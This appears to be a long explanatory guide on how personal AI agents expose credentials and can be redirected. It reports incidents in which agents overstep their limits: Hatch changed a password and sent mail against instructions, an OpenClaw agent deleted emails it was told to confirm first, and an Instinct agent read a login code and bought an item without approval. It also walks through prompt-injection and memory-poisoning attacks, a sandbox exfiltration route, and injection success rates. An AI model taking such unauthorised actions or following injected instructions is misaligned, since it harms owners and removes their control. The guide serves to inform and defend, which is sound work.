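Someone else can also add orders to those the owner gives. On 21 September 2026, Patrick Wardle, a security researcher and founder of the Objective-See Foundation, published a way to do this with Muse's Mac app, which Meta had released four days earlier. With the user's permission, the app can read local files, messages, notes and the calendar.

Normally, when a user dictates to Muse, Meta's AI assistant, Muse sends the recording to Meta, which turns it into text. An undocumented setting on the Mac controlled where Muse sent the recording. Any program running under the user's login could change that address without special permission, according to The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026). After an attacker changed it, the recording and text went to a small program the attacker was running on the same Mac.

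Wardle showed that this program could read what the user had dictated and add further instructions, which Muse trusted and followed. For example, when a user asked for tomorrow's appointments, the program could add a second request without the user knowing. Muse also sent an access token with the dictation. The attacker could use that token to read the chat history and give Muse orders without waiting for the user to speak again.

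The token worked beyond the Mac because one Muse account can be signed in on several devices. Wardle used it to make Muse on his own iPhone report the phone's exact location, scan for nearby Bluetooth devices and list the smart-home commands it could send. In his tests, Muse drafted messages but didn't send them on its own.

The attacker first had to be able to run code on the Mac. The attack didn't break the macOS protection that keeps one app from reading another's saved passwords, and it didn't show a failure in the cloud system that separates Muse users from each other. It was serious because of the access the owner had already given Muse. Wardle also warned that security software might miss the attack, since the commands would come from a legitimate app.

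Meta fixed the Mac app within a day by removing the setting. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, called the flaw a local privilege escalation rather than a remote exploit, meaning that an attacker would already need access to the machine and could use the flaw to gain more. Wardle confirmed on 22 September that the patch worked. He hadn't told Meta before publishing, and argued that going public informs users and is often the fastest way to get such a bug fixed. It also let anyone copy the method until Meta's patch arrived.

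Singleton's description is accurate but less reassuring than it sounds. According to The Hacker News, Wardle pointed out that a remote attacker could get the necessary foothold by tricking the user into pasting a single command. In a shared home, a flatmate could have run the command themselves on an unlocked Mac, without tricking anyone. If people shared a login, a malicious program that one of them downloaded would have had the access it needed to redirect another's dictation.

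Installing the update closes this route. But removing the setting wouldn't by itself cancel a token that someone had already captured.

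## How passwords, tokens and login codes are exposed

The Muse token that Wardle captured let him give orders because Meta's service accepted it from anyone. Most credentials work this way. Security engineers call them bearer secrets, and whoever holds one can use it from any machine for anything it permits (Ganesan, *Agent Authenticator*, 2026). An owner therefore needs to know where copies of each credential could end up and how to disable a stolen copy.

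### What the agent holds

An agent that signs in to a website the way a person does needs a password and sometimes a one-time code. The site then gives the browser a session cookie that keeps it signed in. A connector instead uses an access token, usually with a refresh token for getting a new access token when the old one expires. An API key is a string that one program uses to call another, for example when a self-hosted agent sends text to its model's provider.

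Services set their own rules, so the entries below are typical rather than fixed.

| Credential | Where it usually is | Who can copy it | How long it works | Does a new password end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | A password manager, the browser, or a chat or file where the owner typed it | Anyone who can read that place, or a fake login page | Until the owner changes it | Yes |
| Session cookie | The browser's data on the host | Malware under the owner's login, or anyone who controls the host | Hours to months | On some services; others leave open sessions alone |
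| Access and refresh tokens | The provider's servers, or a file on a self-hosted agent's machine | Anyone who breaks into either | Often about an hour for an access token; weeks or longer for a refresh token | Often not; the owner has to disconnect the app |
| API key | A settings file on the host | Any program running under the same login | Until someone deletes it, unless it has an expiry date | Normally not |
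| One-time code | A text message, a mailbox or an authenticator app | Anyone who can read the messages or open the app | Seconds to minutes, usually for one use | It expires by itself |

Changing the password after a break-in, as most people do, may not lock out a thief who has a stolen session, token or API key. The owner also needs to sign out everywhere, disconnect apps that have access to the account and replace the API keys. It's best to do this from a different device, because malware on the affected one could copy the new credentials too.

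An authenticator app calculates its codes from a stored secret and the time. Each code soon expires, but someone who copies the secret can keep producing valid codes until the owner sets up the app again.

Revoking a token doesn't erase what an agent has already copied. Testers of Instinct, a personal agent from the San Francisco start-up Spear Street Technology, reported that it kept their emails and went on summarising them after they withdrew its access to their mail, according to SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Old copies would be enough to explain this. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026) describes continued access to the inboxes, which would be worse because it would mean that a credential still worked.

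### Files on the host's disk

A self-hosted agent has to store its credentials where it can use them without the owner present, often in an ordinary file. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw frequently keeps API keys in unencrypted text files or small local databases. Disk encryption protects these files if someone steals the computer while it's switched off, but malware on a running computer can usually still open any file the owner can.

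An intruder on an OpenClaw host can also search for system passwords, private keys and command history, according to *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026). A break-in may therefore expose more than the agent's own keys.

Ganesan describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of Nx, a software package for programmers, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malware also used AI tools already installed on the machines to look for secrets. Programmers keep more keys on their machines than most people, so an ordinary owner would probably lose fewer. But an owner who installs OpenClaw and connects several services starts to store the same kinds of credentials as a programmer.

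Many of these credentials stay valid for a long time. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, programs that connect agents to outside services. The analysis found that 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard way to give an app limited access without sharing a password.

### Gateways open to the internet

OpenClaw's gateway normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and its documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote use. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) reports that some owners instead expose their control pages, which store API keys for several AI services.

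Security companies count such pages by scanning internet addresses. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", after the product's earlier names. Bitsight's count comes from Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. SecurityScorecard describes its scan in *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the exact total. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) includes a later Censys figure.

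| Date in 2026 | Source of the count | Instances | What the scan found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Control pages with a matching title |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight (Cruz) | More than 30,000 | Instances seen over the whole period |
| Reported by 9 February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Instances on 28,663 internet addresses |
| 31 March | Censys, via CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Instances that answered a probe that day |

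The companies searched in different ways, so these numbers don't measure growth over time. CyberDesserts describes the March figure as a sharp fall from a peak in February, although it is higher than any of the earlier counts in the table. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats a much larger figure of about 500,000 from other reports, along with a count of more than 15,000 instances that an attacker could exploit directly.

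The number of instances a stranger could get into matters more than the number visible, and it is much smaller. Censys found that most of the pages still required a token before showing anything useful. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 instances as vulnerable to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run their own commands on the machine. The vulnerable share is 35.4% on SecurityScorecard's own page but 63% in Infosecurity Magazine, so the count is safer to rely on.

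People look for these machines. A decoy computer run by the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, logged 52 requests mentioning OpenClaw or other AI tools between 10 March and 13 April 2026. That is a small number from one decoy, but one successful scan is enough to find an open gateway.

Owners could be attacked even if they kept the gateway off the internet. Ying and colleagues describe a flaw, CVE-2026-25253, that an attacker could exploit by getting the owner to click a link. The owner's browser then connected to a gateway the attacker controlled and sent it the login token. The attacker could use the token to run commands on the owner's machine. Affected owners have to replace the token as well as install a patched version.

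OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said the main breaches come from users who don't read its guidelines (The Star, *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*, 2026). His explanation fits the exposed control pages, because the default setting keeps them private. It doesn't fit the link attack or the unencrypted keys, which were weaknesses in the software itself.

### Add-ons that leak or steal keys

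Owners extend an agent with skills, which are add-ons that combine written instructions with program code. On many systems, a skill runs with the same access as the agent, so it can read the agent's keys without requesting them.

In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often skills expose credentials. They randomly sampled 10% of the 170,226 skills listed on SkillsMP, a large marketplace, on 12 February 2026. After an automated search for suspicious handling of credentials, they ran 3,156 skills in a sandbox with fake keys, each marked to make leaks traceable. They ran each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile text in the material it had to read. Three researchers then reviewed the suspicious cases.

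Researchers confirmed problems in 520 of the 17,022 sampled skills, or 3.1%. Of these, 437 contained careless mistakes and 83 were malicious. One malicious skill offered weather forecasts while its code read the user's credential file and sent it to an attacker.

At a rate of 3.1% per skill, an owner who picked ten skills at random would have about a 27% chance of getting at least one of the 520 kind (1 − (1 − 0.031)^10). The chance of getting at least one malicious skill would be about 5%. These are rough estimates, because owners don't pick at random and popular skills may be safer. They are also based on SkillsMP, not on OpenClaw's own store, ClawHub. The security company Koi counted 341 malicious skills on ClawHub in a report that the SANS Internet Storm Center listed in early 2026. Ying and colleagues found in March that ClawHub didn't rigorously check skills' code before publishing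 it.

Chen and colleagues reported all 520 skills to SkillsMP. The marketplace removed the 83 malicious ones, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases where they had written a secret directly into the code. Those secrets mostly put the developers' own accounts at risk rather than the accounts of people who installed the skills. The fixes were incomplete because the same secrets remained in more than 50 independent copies of the code. Deleting a secret from the code doesn't stop it working, so the developer has to cancel it with the service that issued it.

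### Secrets in the agent's context, logs and output

The most common fault that Chen and colleagues found was a leftover debugging line, which programmers add to print values while they test. It accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in the careless skills. An ordinary program would show a printed token only to the user, but an agent system often feeds printed text into the model's context, the material the model works from. One skill for Google's office apps printed both its access token and its refresh token, so anyone who could give that agent instructions could ask it for them.

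An agent can also pick up a secret without any faulty add-on. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) reconstructs a case from a user's report, using dummy keys. The owner asks OpenClaw to find out why a project on their computer doesn't work. The agent sensibly opens the project's settings files, which contain API keys, and may then quote the keys in its answer. The keys are now in the conversation as well as on the disk, and if the model is hosted, they have also gone to the provider.

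The study draws on 162 Reddit posts and 180 security issues from OpenClaw's public code repository. Exposure of sensitive data was among the most common kinds of weakness. OpenClaw's maintainers had closed 137 of the 180 issues when the researchers collected them, but closing an issue doesn't always mean it was fixed.

Some agents have published what look like API keys. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched posts and comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 572 strings in the format of an API key, from 101 agents. Any of these could be an example or an expired key, so the figure counts possible leaks, not accounts open to strangers. An owner who sees a real key in an agent's output should replace the key even if they delete the message at once, because they can't tell whether anyone has copied it.

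### Instinct and the login code

Instinct works from a cloud computer with a browser, the owner's connected accounts and stored credentials, according to Fingerprint's *How to Detect Instinct’s AI Agent*. When a website requires a login code, Instinct normally texts the owner, who replies with the code. Business Insider reported a September 2026 case in which Instinct took a login code from its owner's mailbox to complete a task.

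A login code is meant to show that the account's owner is taking part in the login. When an agent texts the owner to ask for the code, the owner learns that a login is under way and can refuse. If the agent reads the code itself, the website still receives a correct code and can't detect that the owner had no part in the login.

An agent that can get both the password and the login code also makes an account easier to break into. In a made-up example, a thief has a 1-in-100 chance of getting the password and an independent 1-in-100 chance of getting the code, so the chance of getting both is 1 in 10,000. But if one agent stores the password and reads the mailbox where the codes arrive, anyone who takes control of the agent gets both. If the chance of that is 1 in 100, a break-in is about 100 times as likely as the owner probably thinks. The code still stops a thief who has only the password.

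The owner can protect an account by keeping the second login step where the agent can't reach it. A hardware security key would work, as would an authenticator app on a phone whose screen and notifications the agent can't read. If a site sends codes only by email, the owner can move that account to an address they haven't connected to the agent. The agent will then have to wait for the owner at some logins, which is inconvenient but seems worth it for a bank account.

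### Letting a broker fill in the login

The simplest way to log an agent in to a website is to type the password into the chat. The password then enters the model's context and perhaps a stored transcript, and anyone who obtains it can use it from any machine until the owner changes it. A credential broker avoids this by filling in the login without putting the password in the model's context.

1Password, a password-manager company, offers a broker for Claude. When Claude needs to sign in, 1Password's desktop app shows the owner which saved login matches. The owner can approve it, choose another or refuse. If they approve, the app sends the login over an encrypted channel to 1Password's browser extension. Claude stops reading the page while the extension fills in and submits the form. If the submission fails, the extension clears the fields before Claude resumes reading. Claude receives the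 username, the login's title, its saved websites and whether the sign-in worked.

The extension fills in a login only on a page that matches the website saved with it, so it won't fill in a bank login on a convincing copy of the bank's page at another address. It discards its copy of the login when the task ends or the browser closes, and after nine hours at the latest. Each new agent session needs a new approval. The prompt appears on the Mac and can't be answered from the owner's phone. This stops someone who has borrowed only the phone from approving a session, but it also stops the owner from approving one while out with only the phone.

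The product requires a Mac, doesn't support passkeys, and may not work on sites that use a Google login, according to 1Password's set-up guide. With the owner's approval, it can also fill in one-time codes from the same saved login as the password. This is convenient, but it again puts both steps of the login in one place.

1Password acknowledges that malware running under the owner's login could interfere with the broker. Ganesan also points out that secrets in a vault are still bearer secrets, which work for anyone who copies them. As an alternative, Ganesan proposes giving the agent a separate key for each service, locked in the computer's security hardware, and issuing tokens that are useless without that key. The design has not been fully implemented, and even if it worked as designed, a misled agent could still misuse the services it has permission to use.

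A broker has the same gap, because it controls only the login. 1Password states that its guarantees don't cover the agent's behaviour once a session exists. In Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, Rishi Bhargava, whose company Descope sells identity security, raises a similar concern about agents that get passwords through a vault and then operate without restrictions.

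An agent with access to a shopping account can place an order without seeing a card number. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement* reports that Annica Benning, an Instinct user, returned a swimsuit and asked the agent to suggest alternatives. It sent her a link to approve its choice. She says she never approved it, but the shop confirmed the purchase of a bikini. She explained that Instinct asks for approval when it pays by credit card, but this order used store credit. Hiding her password from the agent wouldn't have prevented the order, because the agent already had access to her account.

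The nine-hour limit applies to the broker's copy of the password. It doesn't end the login session either, because the website sets how long its own cookie lasts. An owner who wants the agent's access to end with the task should sign out of the site, or choose "sign out of all devices" if the agent's browser runs in the cloud.

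## How hostile content can redirect an agent

An attacker who can't get hold of the owner's phone or steal a token can still try prompt injection, for example by sending the owner an email with hidden instructions for the agent. A password broker doesn't stop this, because the agent acts through access the owner gave it.

### Why a model can't reliably separate orders from data

A language model works from one long sequence of text. The developer's instructions usually come first, followed by the owner's request and then by whatever the agent's tools return, such as an email or a web page. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train the model to follow the owner and treat tool results as information. But the model learns this only as a tendency, and wording that the developers didn't anticipate can lead it to follow instructions in a tool result.

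Ordinary software can keep instructions and data apart. A website that looks up a customer in a database can send the command and the customer's name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command, whatever the customer typed. A language model has no separate channel for data. According to Superalign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre holds that models can't reliably separate data from instructions.

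Training a model to ignore every instruction in an email wouldn't work either, because owners often want the agent to act on what it reads. A parent might ask it to deal with an email in which the school requests a form by Friday. The agent should follow the school's request but not a fraudster's imitation of it. To tell them apart, it has to judge who wrote each email and what the owner would want, and it can get this wrong, as people do.

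### From an email to a stolen shop account

Suppose the agent that could get into a shop account through its owner's mailbox can also send mail. An attacker who knows the owner's email address requests a password reset at the shop, which sends a link to the mailbox. The attacker then sends the owner an email that looks like a newsletter but also contains instructions in text the same colour as the background. The owner wouldn't see them, but an agent that reads the underlying text would.

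Later the owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The agent opens the inbox, and the newsletter's text enters the model's context along with the owner's request. If the attack fails, the model treats the hidden instructions as part of the email and perhaps warns the owner about them. If it succeeds, the model treats them as part of its task. The agent then finds the shop's password reset link and sends it to the attacker, who sets a new password and orders something with the stored card.

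The owner may see only a normal summary, since the hidden text can also include an instruction to leave the newsletter out. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, argues that ordinary users can't be expected to spot such attacks, according to VentureBeat.

An attacker doesn't have to choose victims carefully. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a published report on how it tested the model, Anthropic points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. The password reset in the example takes the attacker some effort for each victim, but an instruction to forward recent messages would not.

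### Willison's three conditions

Willison describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send data out. In the example, the reset link is private, the newsletter is untrusted, and the agent can send mail. Removing any one of these conditions would have prevented the theft.

| What the owner removes | Example | Why the theft fails | What an attacker could still do |
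|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | An agent with no connected accounts compares hotel prices | There is nothing worth stealing | Mislead the owner about the hotels |
| Untrusted content | An agent works only on files the owner wrote | The attacker can't get any text to the model | Nothing by this route |
| A way to send data out | An agent sorts mail but can't send it or open web pages | The data stays where it is | Hide an email or distort a summary |

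A mailbox meets two of the conditions because it holds private messages and anyone can write to it. An owner who wants an agent to read mail can therefore either stop the agent from sending information out or limit it to mail from a few known senders. The second option works only while those senders keep control of their own accounts.

The ways an agent can leak data are also easy to overlook. An agent that can't send mail but can open web pages could put the reset link inside a web address and open that address, which would send the link to whoever runs the site. It could also put the link in a calendar invitation to an outside guest or submit it through a form on a website.

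Researchers at PromptArmor, a security company, found that a hidden instruction in a harmless-looking file could make Claude Cowork send out private data without the user approving anything, Superalign reports. Claude Cowork's sandbox restricted which services the agent's code could contact, but the data went out through one of the permitted services.

The three conditions concern data theft, so an agent that lacks one of them may still be vulnerable to other injections. An agent that can delete files or spend money could do so on a stranger's instructions without sending any data out. Meta's Rule of Two, a limit covered later, also accounts for such actions.

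### Success rates in February and July 2026

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures on how often these attacks succeed, with separate results for each surface, meaning the kind of environment in which the agent works. In coding tests the agent handles program files and commands, in computer-use tests it operates a graphical screen, and in browser tests it reads and uses web pages. Each test has multiple scenarios in which an attacker tries to get the agent to take a specific harmful action.

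Anthropic tests coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks as it goes. The table combines results from Anthropic's 2026 *System Cards* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February) and Claude Opus 5 (July). Percentages are the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | Surface | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
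|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 1 | 17.8% | 9.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Browser | 10 | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Opus 5 | Coding | 200 | 32.5% (13 of 40) | 10% (4 of 40) |
| Opus 5 | Computer use | 200 | 7.1% (1 of 14) | 7.1% (1 of 14) |
| Opus 5 | Browser | 10 | 8.5% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

Every row except the browser row for Opus 4.6 is for a model that reasons at length before acting. The safeguards also differ. For Opus 5, the coding and computer-use tests added probes, which inspect what a tool returns and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. The browser test used auto mode, which combines the probes with a separate classifier that blocks tool calls it labels dangerous, so an attack has to get past both.

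Anthropic made the tests harder between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, which probably explains why the table lists worse results for Opus 5 against attacks in coding and, without safeguards, in the browser. Opus 4.8, the model just before Opus 5, is a fairer comparison because it faced the same tests. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 23 of the 40 coding scenarios, 7 of the 14 computer-use scenarios and 81 of the 129 browser scenarios. Opus 5 did better on all three, by a very large margin in the browser.

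Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark allows some comparison between companies. Gray Swan built it with AI developers and two government institutes, using attacks submitted to a public competition. The version Anthropic used to test Opus 5 had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. An attacker had a 2.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

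The best result for another company's model was 16.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark. The three variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 20.0% (Sol), 30.4% (Terra) and 43.9% (Luna). Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have included some, so this difference doesn't obviously favour Claude. These results predate the GPT-6 models and can't be used to rank them.

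Newer Claude models appear to have kept the gains. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as its most robust model so far on Gray Swan's benchmark, which by then had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test, but adds that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

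The model that reads a hostile page may not be the one the owner chose. Fable 5.1 passes some requests to the older Opus 4.8 when a classifier blocks them. Anthropic's injection tests of Fable 5.1 include the answers Opus 4.8 gave in its place.

### What repeated attempts do to the risk

An attacker can try more than once, so it's tempting to work out the long-run risk from the success rate of one attempt. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. It then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chance of the next, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

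1 − (1 − p)^n

A single attack attempt against Opus 4.6 in computer use succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 86% after 10 attempts and almost 100% after 200. Anthropic measured 78.6% after 200.

The formula fails because the scenarios weren't equally hard. The measured figure of 78.6% matches 11 out of 14 scenarios, and the later computer-use test had 14. This suggests that all 200 attempts failed in three scenarios, which would be almost impossible if every attempt in every scenario had a 17.8% chance of success. If instead three scenarios were impossible to break and each attempt in the other 11 had a 22.7% chance, the average for a single attempt would still be 17.8%, and after 200 attempts the attacker would have broken 11 of the 14 scenarios, or 78.6%. The real chances surely varied more than in this example.

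If the chance of success in each scenario stays fixed across attempts, the formula gives the highest share of scenarios that an attacker could expect to break for a given average chance. Any difference in difficulty between scenarios lowers the actual share, so the formula overestimates it. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts, because p would rise between attempts.

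Opus 5's computer-use result is more extreme. Without safeguards, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was therefore about 7.5%. At a rate of 0.54%, the formula predicts that 200 attempts would break about 66% of the scenarios, but they broke 7.1%. The gap is smaller on Gray Swan's benchmark, where Opus 5's rate of 0.2% for one attempt would give 3.0% after 15, and the measured figure was 2.0%.

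So an owner can't get a reliable estimate by putting a published rate and the number of emails that strangers send in a year into the formula. Few of those emails contain an attack, and the owner can't tell from an average over scenarios whether their set-up is like the one scenario that broke or the 13 that didn't.

If an attack email succeeds 0.2% of the time on average, an attacker who sends one to 10,000 comparable agents should compromise about 20 of them on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But those agents share the same model and often have similar tools, so a particular email is likely to work on many of them or on none. An owner could go a long time without trouble and then be compromised on the same day as many others.

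Attack success rates for the same model can vary widely even on one test. For Opus 4.8 in the browser without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, but attackers succeeded at least once in 63% of the scenarios because they had ten attempts at each. With auto mode on, 0.08% of attempts succeeded. VentureBeat put the 31% in a headline and made clear that it applied before the safeguards, but someone who remembered only the number could easily think that a third of attacks on Claude's browser agent succeed. A success rate means little without knowing the surface tested, the number of attempts, the safeguards and whether it counts attempts or scenarios.

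### Poisoned memory, identity and skills

The attack on the shop account starts and ends within one task. A hidden instruction can affect the agent for much longer if it causes the agent to change something it stores and rereads later. OpenClaw, for example, keeps a memory of facts and past work, files that describe its identity and how it should behave, and the skills it has installed, all of which shape what it does in later sessions.

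Suppose a web page gets the agent to save a note that the owner's accountant has a new email address. Nothing harmful happens until April, when the owner asks for some tax records to be sent to the accountant and the agent sends them to the attacker. By then the hostile page is gone, and the agent is relying on its own notes, which it has good reason to trust. Deleting an email or blocking a website doesn't remove what the agent has already saved.

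*Your Agent, Their Asset* (April 2026) measured how much poisoning an agent's stored state helps an attacker. The researchers ran 12 attack scenarios on a live OpenClaw installation with four models. The attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time when the stored state was clean, and between 64% and 74% of the time after the researchers had poisoned the agent's memory, identity or skills.

The higher figures apply to an agent that is already poisoned, so they don't measure the chance that an email from a stranger will succeed. The attacker first has to poison the agent, through an injection or a malicious skill that the owner installs. The sample of skills from the SkillsMP marketplace described earlier suggests that a malicious skill is quite a realistic route if the owner installs many skills. The test also covered only twelve scenarios, and its models date from spring 2026, so newer ones might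 resist better. But it used a live installation with its usual files and tools, which is closer to what an OpenClaw owner has at home than a simulated task is.

Stored state also weakens protection based on Willison's conditions, because sessions that each seem safe from a hostile website can together meet all three conditions if they share a memory. For example, an owner might have one session that browses the web without access to mail, and another that handles mail but never opens a web page. A hostile page could get the browsing session to save a note that the mail session later reads. The owner has to count the conditions across every session that shares a memory, or give the browsing agent a separate memory.

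An owner who suspects an injection should check what the agent has saved as well as what it did. OpenClaw owners can read its memory and identity files. A clean copy from before the incident is useful to compare against, because a short false note is hard to spot among hundreds of true ones.

### How close the problem is to being solved

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on 129 browser scenarios in which no attack succeeded, even though professional attackers made ten attempts at each. The article also notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

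The zero result is due in large part to auto mode. Without safeguards, Opus 5 let through 3.7% of attempts in the browser test, and Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, let through 29.7%. With auto mode, both let through none. The result therefore applies to an Anthropic product with auto mode on. Someone who connects Opus 5 to their own OpenClaw gets the model without the rest of that system. Even in Cowork, an owner who doesn't use auto mode has only the probes, and Anthropic didn't report a browser result for the probes alone.

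Finding no failures in 129 scenarios also doesn't rule them out. If the scenarios were a random sample of what an owner's agent might face, the agent could still be vulnerable in as many as 2.3% of situations, at the usual 95% confidence level. The scenarios aren't a random sample, because people chose them and attackers will look for situations that the test left out.

Earlier 0% attack success rates haven't lasted. No attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 on an older version of the computer-use test when the model reasoned at length. Anthropic then had Gray Swan supply a stronger attacker, which succeeded against the same model on 28.0% of single attempts and in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and this result is a clear example. When Opus 4.5 came out, Willison described it as still susceptible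 to prompt injection, which proved right.

Gray Swan's benchmark has a similar limit. It consists of attacks that worked across several models in a competition, and Anthropic reports results only for models that the competition didn't target. Models that people attack directly typically do worse, because some of the attacks fit their weaknesses. The 2.0% for Opus 5 therefore measures only how it handles attacks written for other models. When Anthropic published the card, it was still setting up a bug bounty in which people would attack Opus 5 itself.

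Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, voiced that suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful during a test, its published rate of successful injections will be too low.

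Some features of the tests make attacks easier than they would be in real use. The attacker knows the scenario, can practise on it and gets up to 200 attempts, while a real attacker usually doesn't know what tools the owner has connected and risks detection with each attempt. In the computer-use test of Opus 4.6, the agent could always find the hostile text, and the tasks were simpler than real ones. Anthropic expects attacks to succeed less often in real use, which seems right for an ordinary owner whom nobody has singled out.

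Self-hosted agents are in a much worse position. Their owners choose the model, often partly on price, and cheaper models tend to resist injection less well. GPT-5.6 Luna was more than twice as easy to redirect as Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that the cheap Claude Haiku 5.5 resists injection less well than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when it operates a graphical screen. An OpenClaw owner who picks such a model must also personally add any checks on incoming text, and by default the agent runs commands without asking.

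The claim that injection is nearly solved is plausible for a well-protected browser agent facing ordinary, untargeted attacks, but not for personal agents in general, and certainly not for an OpenClaw that reads its owner's mail with a budget model. Discussing an earlier browser agent, Anthropic wrote that even a 1% attack success rate is a meaningful risk and that no browser agent is immune. How much that risk matters depends on the harm a successful attack could do. For an agent that compares hotel prices, a 1% rate is a nuisance. An owner whose agent can access a bank account would do better to remove one of the three conditions, because that also protects against attacks that haven't been tested yet.

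## How an agent can exceed its instructions without an attacker

An agent can do things its owner didn't want even if it never receives a hostile email. A task's scope is the set of actions the owner has authorised for it, which is usually much narrower than what the agent is able to do. For example, an owner who connects a mailbox so the agent can look up a booking reference may also have let it send mail, but hasn't asked it to send any.

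### Three ways to overstep

Suppose an owner asks an agent to book a hotel in York for a weekend in May. The agent could misunderstand the request and book two weekends. It could also understand the request correctly but, when the saved hotel login doesn't work, reset the password through the owner's mailbox without asking. The booking would be right, but the owner would be locked out of the hotel account. Or, a month later, the agent could notice a train ticket to Leeds in the owner's mail and book a room there, although nobody had asked it to.

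These failures need different remedies. A clearer request helps prevent misunderstandings. It does less to prevent unapproved steps, because an owner can't foresee and forbid every shortcut, so limits on the agent's tools matter more. When an agent acts without being asked, there is no request to clarify, and the cause may be a product setting.

Real incidents are harder to classify because outsiders see only the result. Loris Degioanni of the security company Sysdig argues in Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* that much of what people call autonomy is agents filling gaps in their instructions. That description fits the double booking, but not the case of the OpenClaw agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails after she had told it to confirm first.

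### What testers of Hatch reported

Hatch was Meta's codename for a consumer agent that its employees tested in the summer of 2026, and Muse is presumably the finished product. The Information's *Inside Meta's Efforts* made the incidents public. The account below relies on press coverage of that report, not on anything Meta has published.

Kumari, in *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers*, relays that Hatch got into an employee's Gmail and then changed the password of the employee's account on a health-tracking website without consent. It also sent an email without permission. According to Shopifreaks' *Meta's internal testing of its unreleased Hatch AI agent* (2026), the tester had told Hatch to get approval before sending that email, so a gap in the instructions probably doesn't explain what happened. Another tester asked for a hotel booking, and Hatch instead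 moved their Chase Travel points into an account with the hotel company Hyatt. That looks like a misunderstanding, though Hatch may have made the transfer as a step towards the booking.

Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, got Hatch to reveal a password by emailing the account it could read. This case is closer to the attacks in the previous section, since the request came in an email from someone other than the user. Hatch also directed an employee to order from a scam website. Meta reportedly responded by adding a "hard gate" that makes Hatch ask before taking sensitive actions, and a separate vault for items such as reset links and login codes.

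A different Meta agent caused more trouble with a milder action, posting on an internal forum. In March 2026 an engineer used the in-house tool to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted there, and the agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval, The Information reported. The colleague followed the advice, and for almost two hours engineers could see internal data about employees and users that they weren't supposed to see, according to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026). Meta confirmed the incident and said nobody had mishandled user data. A rule that covered only payments and deletions would not have stopped the post.

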